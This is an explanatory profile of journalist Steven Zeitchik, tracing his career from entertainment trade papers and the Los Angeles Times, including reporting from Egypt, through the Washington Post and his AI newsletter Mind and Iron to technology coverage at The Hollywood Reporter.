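# Steven Zeitchik: A Career From Entertainment Reporting to Technology and AI

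## Who is Steven Zeitchik, and what did he cover before the Washington Post?

Steven Zeitchik is an American journalist who has covered film and the entertainment business for about two decades, first for trade papers and then, from 2009 to 2017, for the Los Angeles Times. In October 2017 he joined the Washington Post, where he also began covering technology, including artificial intelligence. He later founded Mind and Iron, a newsletter about how AI and other new technology affect people's lives. In August 2024 he returned to The Hollywood Reporter (THR), where he had worked before 2009. He rejoined as senior awards editor and then became senior editor for technology and politics.

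Steven Zeitchik covered the movie business for most of the years before 2017. He worked at three trade papers, which are written for people in a particular industry: Variety and The Hollywood Reporter (THR) for film and television, and Publishers Weekly for books. Because their readers work in the business, trade reporters can cover a distribution deal without explaining why it matters. Zeitchik then covered Hollywood for a general newspaper. He later became THR's senior editor for technology and politics, as Talking Biz News reported in *Hollywood Reporter names Zeitchik senior editor for tech and politics*.

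### Training and early jobs

The fullest account of Zeitchik's early career is *Steven Zeitchik*, a 2009 Los Angeles Times note in which editors Sallie Hofmeister and Craig Turner announced his hiring to the newsroom. He graduated cum laude from Yeshiva University in New York and earned a master's in journalism at Columbia. His jobs before the Hollywood beat included one in New York at Publishers Weekly and another with the Associated Press, for which he reported on conflict and politics from Jerusalem and the West Bank. The note gives no dates for these jobs and doesn't make clear which came first.

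In 2003 he lived and worked in Berlin on an Arthur F. Burns Fellowship, an exchange program for German and American journalists. An article from that year won him a prize. "Fondly recalling the bad old days", which the International Herald Tribune published on October 7, 2003, was about *Ostalgie*, the German term for nostalgia for East Germany as it was before the Berlin Wall fell. He concluded that Germany was together but hardly unified, according to the newsletter of the Arthur F. Burns Fellowship (2004), which gave his job at the time as news editor of Publishers Weekly. The award goes each year to one American and one German from among the fellowship's own alumni, so the field is a small one. The winners collected theirs, worth 1,000 euros, at a dinner in Berlin in May 2004. (The same text on the website of the International Center for Journalists, ICFJ's *2003 Burns Awards*, bears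 a date in June 2003. That must be a mistake, since the winning article did not yet exist.)

*Steven Zeitchik*, his speaker biography for the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, still lists the prize. It also lists him as a member of one of the festival's film awards juries and as the author of a sports memoir, *My Green Obsession*.

He also reviewed documentaries for the Forward, a Jewish newspaper in New York. His author page there, *Steven Zeitchik*, has short, undated reviews of *Love Iranian-American Style*, in which the director Tanaz Eshaghian questions her relatives about marriage, and *Pork and Milk*, Valérie Mréjen's film about young Israelis who have left ultra-Orthodox Judaism.

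He then covered Hollywood, first as a staff writer at Daily Variety for more than two years and then at its rival, The Hollywood Reporter, where he wrote about studio business and independent film and ran the movie blog Risky Business. Until 2009 he divided his time between New York and Los Angeles. When editors Hofmeister and Turner announced his hiring, they showed his range by citing his blog posts on the director Sidney Lumet, the cult of the actress Megan Fox and the long-running saga of the Weinstein Company, the independent studio. They may have overstated his talent, but they had no reason to get his subjects wrong.

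### The Los Angeles Times and the reporting from Egypt

The Los Angeles Times hired Zeitchik as a reporter and blogger on the movie industry. He started in November 2009, under the movie editor Tim Swanson, and stayed for eight years. The paper says he covered film and the wider world of Hollywood, including its creative side and its business side, which it calls "increasingly, digital". It also mentions stories from cities "ranging from Cairo to Krakow".

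Cairo is the best documented of these. In February 2011, about three weeks into the uprising against Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's president of 30 years, Zeitchik wrote *Egyptian filmmakers imagine a fertile future*. He reported that filmmakers had already begun shooting documentary footage and hoped to tell stories they had held back under Mubarak. Part of his case for optimism was that the revolution had relied on technology and expression, as filmmaking does. One interviewee granted that there was plenty of reason to be cynical about the Arab world but thought artists would help Egyptians rediscover themselves.

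By December 2011 he was reporting from Cairo, where soldiers and protesters had been fighting near Tahrir Square for four days and at least ten protesters had died. *In Egypt, it's the non-revolution films that speak volumes* (2011) draws on his interviews with the directors Amr Salama and Mohamed Diab, friends who were both public faces of the democracy movement. Each had a recent film that never mentioned national politics. Salama's *Asmaa* follows a woman with HIV who can get a life-saving treatment only if she reveals how she caught the virus, which she refuses to do on principle. Diab's *Cairo 678* is about several women who come forward with allegations of sexual harassment, which Egypt had no law against until 2008.

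Zeitchik argued that these films addressed the revolution better than films about it did, and he gave two reasons. The first was censorship. The board that vetted scripts under Mubarak was still at work and had again rejected a project of Salama's about Muslims and Christians, though *Asmaa* had got past it. The second was the audience. Diab told him that Egyptians were tired of images of protest and that the few theatrical films about the uprising had failed commercially. The directors could not have been responding to the uprising, which began on January 25, 2011. *Cairo 678* had opened a month earlier, and Salama finished editing *Asmaa* the day before.

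Zeitchik reported from close up, describing a packed weekday showing of *Asmaa* that ended in loud applause and a man in the restaurant who complained to a waiter about "rebels" talking to journalists. The reporting is also narrow, because its thesis rests largely on what two friends said about their own films. He did include opponents' complaints: three lawsuits against *Cairo 678* before it opened, an accusation that Salama was cashing in on the revolution, and a claim, which Zeitchik called bizarre, that the Muslim Brotherhood was behind *Asmaa*.

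A longer feature from April 2012, the Los Angeles Times' *In Egypt, change comes slowly to pop culture*, is almost certainly his as well. It includes the same breakfast with Salama, with nearly the same remark about the fear of speaking out, and the same man who complained to Diab's waiter. It features many more people than the February article and has little of its optimism. Salama had resubmitted his rejected script soon after Mubarak fell, and the censors refused it again, still claiming that no tension existed between Cairo's Muslims and its Coptic Christians. Ziad Fahmy, a historian of the modern Middle East at Cornell University, explained that the government may have fallen, but the censorship apparatus was the same and so were many of the people in power.

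The feature goes beyond a follow-up by comparing art forms, and the differences depend largely on distribution. Music had changed most, perhaps because a band could put a track on YouTube without asking anyone's permission. Cairokee, an indie-rock group with a small following under Mubarak, posted "Sout al Horeya" ("Voice of Freedom"), which drew several million views and became the revolution's unofficial anthem. Bassem Youssef, a heart surgeon, went from homemade YouTube satire to his own show on an independent satellite channel, with a staff of four. Filmmakers could not avoid the need for permission in this way. Karim El Hakim, who co-directed a documentary about the 18 days in Tahrir Square, had shown it at Sundance but said he could not show it in Egypt because he did not belong to the national cinema syndicate. Mohamed Khan, then 69 and the oldest director in the piece, said it was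 too soon for a film about the revolution and that his own would take years.

Zeitchik also reported for the paper from Greece during its economic crisis and from Ukraine during Russia's intervention in Crimea, according to the Washington Post's hiring announcement, which Roush (2017) published in *Washington Post hires Zeitchik to cover business of entertainment*. When THR rehired him, Talking Biz News, in *Hollywood Reporter hires Zeitchik as an editor*, quoted the magazine's description of "frequent" reporting tours to places such as Cairo and Ukraine.

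### From movies to screens

The Post's editors also gave the clearest list of his domestic coverage. As Roush reproduced it, the list included the maneuvering in the cable business that put *The Walking Dead* on the air, the early development of the musical *Hamilton*, then a long shot, and the "disruptive onslaught" of streaming services such as Netflix. Zeitchik had been hired to cover the movie industry, but by 2017 he had also covered television, theater and streaming.

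Zeitchik himself described the same drift in a May 2016 essay, *For the VR generation, the differences between TV and movies may already be irrelevant* (2016). It was part of the Los Angeles Times' *The Blur* (2016), a special series by six of the paper's writers on the vanishing line between film and television. The occasion for the series was *O.J.: Made in America*, a 464-minute documentary that ESPN was about to open in theaters before showing it on television in five parts.

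Zeitchik supported his argument with examples, including one he reported in person. He visited the New York post-production offices of *The Night Of*, an eight-episode HBO crime drama that appeared to be an ordinary cable series, and found Steven Zaillian, an Oscar-winning screenwriter, nearly a year into the work. According to Zeitchik, Zaillian had directed every episode, and the scripts were complete before shooting began, whereas television writers often stay only an episode or two ahead of production. The *O.J.* documentary supported the same argument from the other direction, since Ezra Edelman, a feature director, had conceived it as a film and it then grew. Zeitchik also cited a short by Chloë Sevigny that was to premiere at the Cannes Film Festival and then go to Refinery29, a women's lifestyle website.

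Zeitchik thought it mostly did not matter to viewers whether a stand-alone film on Netflix or Amazon was called film or television. It mattered in Hollywood because the two had different pay structures and separate awards. It also mattered in newsrooms, where film and television writing had long been separate departments and nobody was sure which should handle these films. He wrote that reporters on either beat were "increasingly crossing over", and he expected critics to follow, until a general screen critic replaced the specialists.

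He based this view on history, calling the division between film and television "an accident of technology". Theaters and the studios that supplied them came first, so television had to find a niche when it arrived. Streaming and phones had since removed the reason for that niche. He thought the division survived mostly out of institutional habit, though he saw one real difference in craft, since a series on a network or basic cable has to pause for commercials. He did not expect the labels to disappear soon, because old Hollywood companies do not give up their designations easily.

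His boldest prediction was about virtual reality. People had always watched together either in a theater or around a set at home, but apps already let friends on different continents watch something together in VR. He predicted that as these apps spread, the idea that a platform dictates a kind of viewing would "evaporate". He admitted that people then used VR only in short bursts, and that some studios put it in their home entertainment division, alongside bargain DVDs.

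The essay's production details are specific and first-hand, but its broader claims are not. Zeitchik gave no figure or source for his statement that a generation was coming of age having watched most of its entertainment on neither a film screen nor a television, and he did not name the producers who told him they were moving into television. Still, the essay is an early and fairly complete example of how he could use the movie beat to ask what happens to an art form, and to the people who work in it, when the technology that delivers it changes.

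Zeitchik wrote mostly about film until the end of his time at the Los Angeles Times. His last articles there, from the fall of 2017, are mostly about new releases such as *Battle of the Sexes*, *The Square* and *Molly's Game*, and a few ran after he had left. An exception, published on September 26, 2017, reported that some of Hollywood's biggest names were joining with the country's largest theater chain to offer virtual reality to people who did not want to buy a headset. The Post announced his hiring that same week, and he was due to start there on October 23.

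## How did his beat at the Washington Post come to include technology and AI?

The Washington Post hired Zeitchik to cover the business of entertainment, not technology. David Cho, the paper's financial editor, and his deputy, Zachary Goldfarb, announced this to the staff in the September 2017 memo that Roush published. They praised him for getting exclusives from inside the industry and for his ability to "step back to see the big ideas shaping television, movies and music". He would live in New York and travel often to Los Angeles, so the Post would have a reporter in both centers of the business.

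The memo's closest reference to technology was its mention of his streaming coverage. That coverage was probably a natural way into the subject, because by 2017 Netflix and Amazon were making their own films and series, and a reporter on Hollywood's finances could hardly leave technology companies out.

Nearly two years into the job, he was still writing about the studios. In August 2019 Zeitchik (2019) covered the dispute between Disney and Sony over Spider-Man, in an article that the Indian broadcaster NDTV republished. Sony held the film rights to the character, while Disney's Marvel Studios had produced the most recent films. In his opening sentence he addressed readers who follow every comic-book property in Hollywood, the only group a trade paper would have needed to address, as well as those who "just generally think 'Avengers' was kind of cool".

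It is unclear when he added technology, including AI, to this beat. The 2017 memo predates the change, and his later biographies give no date. His biography for Impact AI, an event site of the Toronto innovation center MaRS, describes him as a journalist who has covered "culture and technology" for more than two decades. That description fits his later work better than his years on the movie beat.

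The date he left is uncertain too. When THR hired him in 2024, it said he had spent five and a half years at the Post, but in 2025 it said six. Counting from his planned start in fall 2017, he would have left around April 2023 by the first figure and around October 2023 by the second. Rounding could explain the difference.

### Mind and Iron

He next founded Mind and Iron, where he was lead journalist. The Impact AI biography describes it as a platform for examining technological change "from a human perspective", with a free weekly newsletter. His author page at the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, describes it similarly. Neither gives a launch date, but both present Mind and Iron as his current work and don't mention THR, so he had probably started it before he returned to the magazine in August 2024.

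Zeitchik was still publishing the newsletter about ten months after he joined THR. He published 12 issues between March 14 and June 20, 2025, all on Fridays, and skipped three weeks.

Most of these issues were mainly about AI, and all but one mentioned AI or an AI company in the headline or the line beneath it. The exception was a "Kids Issue" in May about gene-editing a sick baby and protecting teenagers. He also led with vaccines, speeding and the possible return of the woolly mammoth, but he paired each with something on AI. In the issue on speeding, for instance, he also asked about AI disinformation in the war between Israel and Iran.

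Much of his AI coverage concerned work and government. On May 30 he wrote a guide to which jobs were safe from AI and which were "toast". Three weeks earlier he wrote about a company building an AI scientist. In another May issue he covered the use of AI by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to rewrite housing laws, and in an April issue he asked whether the administration's AI rules could stop mass persuasion. On May 16 his main subject was the Pope's remarks on AI.

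Other issues were about learning and play. In June he wrote about what happens to reading when AI scans text for people, and in May he raised the idea of bringing back the dead to help in the classroom. In March he wrote about a professional gambler competing against an AI over March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. The same issue covered synthetic data, which is generated by a computer rather than collected from the world.

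Zeitchik still covered entertainment. The April 4 issue was about computers imitating a great artist, with the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki as the example. A week later he included the argument for machine-generated movies, and in May he covered the actress Natasha Lyonne's venture into AI. These headlines show which subjects he chose but not what he concluded. He may, for example, have presented the argument for machine-generated movies in order to reject it.

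## What has he done at The Hollywood Reporter since 2024?

THR rehired Zeitchik in August 2024 as senior awards editor, a job that had little to do with technology. He was to edit the magazine's Oscar and Emmy special issues and the weekly features that go with them. He would be based in Los Angeles, work closely with Scott Feinberg, the executive editor of awards, and Beatrice Verhoeven, the deputy awards editor, and report to Jeanie Pyun, the deputy editorial director. THR's announcement, as quoted by Talking Biz News, said he had covered AI, virtual reality and crypto at the Post, as well as the business of entertainment.

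### The move to technology and politics

Less than eight months later, in March 2025, THR named him senior editor, technology and politics. He would focus on AI and other technology in the entertainment world while continuing to write and edit The Race, a set of columns in the magazine's awards coverage.

THR announced the change together with two awards appointments. Verhoeven became awards editor, and Brande Victorian, previously a contributor, joined full-time as her deputy. These appointments explain the headline of MediaPost's *'The Hollywood Reporter' Strengthens Its Awards Team*, which has little to do with Zeitchik's new title. The co-editors in chief, Maer Roshan and Shirley Halperin, praised the two women by name. They discussed Zeitchik's side of the magazine only in general terms, saying that THR remained committed to "tackling the transformative issues impacting our industry",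 particularly in technology, and they did not mention politics.

Zeitchik said he had "long been fascinated by both technology and politics as transformative forces" and that the two were now more powerful and more entwined than ever. He was still publishing Mind and Iron at the time, and his issue that May on DOGE's use of AI to rewrite housing laws is a fair example of that connection.

The magazine's announcement, which Talking Biz News reproduced, also said that he had been a key member of the Post's award-winning technology team and had reported on the relationship between Hollywood and the White House during Donald Trump's first term. It listed a Fulbright grant to Germany, the Burns prize and a certificate in AI from MIT's Sloan School of Management. Such certificates are usually for short courses, not degrees, and THR did not say which course he took or when. The magazine slightly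 overstated his time at the Post under Trump, placing him there for "nearly all" of the first term, although his planned start was nine months into it.

### Ray3 and the Adobe deal

In September 2025 Zeitchik covered the release of Luma AI's video-generating model, Ray3, and Adobe's part in it. Luma AI (2025) announced Ray3 on September 18 as the world's first "reasoning" video model. In AI, "reasoning" usually means working through intermediate steps before giving a result. Luma also called Ray3 the first model to generate high-quality video in 16-bit high dynamic range, which preserves more detail in the brightest and darkest parts of a picture.

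The second was probably more useful to filmmakers. Ray3 could export its video as EXR files, a format that visual-effects artists already use because it leaves them room to adjust light and color afterward. Footage in that format is easier to match with camera footage. Luma also added a Draft Mode for trying out ideas faster.

Through its deal with Luma, Adobe became the first partner to launch Ray3 outside Dream Machine, Luma's own app. Adobe's *Unlock New Creative Possibilities with Luma AI’s Ray3 Video Model* (2025) announced that the model was available in Firefly, Adobe's generative AI app. Adobe also makes Premiere Pro, a standard video editing program, so the deal put Ray3 in front of professional editors, some of whom presumably read THR. Luma named a second partner, Dentsu Digital, which was to use the model for video advertising in Japan. Advertisers may well have found it easier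 to adopt than studios did, since a commercial needs only seconds of usable footage.

### The AI Issue

THR had published a special AI Issue by May 6, 2026, when the aggregator StreamingMeme listed an article about it. Zeitchik introduced the issue in a video, an assignment that fits his most recent announced title, from March 2025.

At about the same time, THR published the "AI 25", its list of the most powerful people in "this burgeoning area of Hollywood AI". The list was out by May 1, when Apple World Today's *Apple exec Amar Subramanya makes the “AI 25” list* (2026) quoted his entry at length. Subramanya, who had worked at Google and Microsoft, replaced John Giannandrea in December 2025, becoming Apple's vice president of AI. He is responsible for the company's foundation models (the large, general-purpose models behind its AI features), machine-learning research, and AI safety and evaluation.

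The entry doesn't credit Subramanya with anything made for a film or series. THR included him because his work at Apple could affect Hollywood. Many people watch Hollywood's products on Apple devices, so what he does with AI there could determine how essential Apple remains as a place to watch them. Apple Studios also employs Hollywood talent, and its success with AI could affect whether filmmakers take their projects there or elsewhere. The magazine thought Apple was having to "play catch-up on AI" and noted that Subramanya was about to get a new boss, incoming chief executive John Ternus. Measuring power by what depends on a person is sensible, but it means someone can make the list largely on what might happen next. Apple World Today credits the entry to the magazine and names no writer, so it can't be taken as Zeitchik's own opinion.

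By then, Hollywood's AI deals had turned out very differently from one another. Disney had agreed to license its characters to OpenAI so that fans could generate short videos of them with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and watch a selection on Disney+. 404 Media's *Disney’s OpenAI Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Save Hollywood* reports that the plan collapsed before anyone could make anything with a Disney character. The article calls the arrangement an utter failure and concludes that "AI slop" is not the future of Hollywood.

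Netflix, meanwhile, had announced a deal to buy the actor and director Ben Affleck's startup, which uses AI to help with post-production. Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) describes the purchase as part of Hollywood's shift from resistance to experimentation, then to selective adoption. Its other examples include an AI avatar of the television host Andy Cohen that helps viewers find something to watch on the streaming service Peacock. Steven Spielberg took a similar position, telling an audience at South by Southwest that he was not for AI "if it replaces a creative individual" but saw its value in many disciplines.

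The success or failure of one deal is weak evidence about the other, because Disney's was for clips that fans would generate themselves, while Affleck's company sells help to people already making a film.

*On This Day... 1776*, a series that the AI Issue video mentions, is a harder case for Spielberg's rule. The director Darren Aronofsky's AI studio, Primordial Soup, made it with *Time* magazine and released the first two episodes in early 2026. Each short episode recounts a day of the American Revolution, 250 years earlier. The makers used several AI tools to create photorealistic scenes with avatars of George Washington, Thomas Paine and Benjamin Franklin. AI supplies the pictures that the audience came to see, which would have required actors, costumes and sets in a conventional production.

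Ben Bitonti, the president of Time Studios, defended the series as an example of "artist-led" use of AI, "not replacing craft but expanding what's possible" (quoted in Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea*, 2026). The defense is strongest if nobody would have paid to film a year of such episodes conventionally, because then the series took no one's job. That seems plausible for very short history videos, but it would be much harder to argue for a feature film.

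The AI Issue does not by itself show that Hollywood has adopted AI. A trade paper can devote an issue to something its readers dread as easily as to something they have adopted, and it cannot adopt a technology on the studios' behalf. StreamingMeme's *THR’s AI issue signals Hollywood’s formal adoption of AI* (2026), a summary of an article by the outlet Quasa, therefore goes too far in treating the issue as formal recognition that AI is now an integral technology in Hollywood rather than a speculative one.

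THR sometimes treated the subject humorously. Probably on May 1, it ran *The AI Roundtable, Featuring HAL, M3GAN, R2-D2 and More* (Svetkey, 2026), a mock panel discussion among five of the best-known artificial intelligences from movies. The topics included the future of humanity and whether any of the panelists planned to destroy it.
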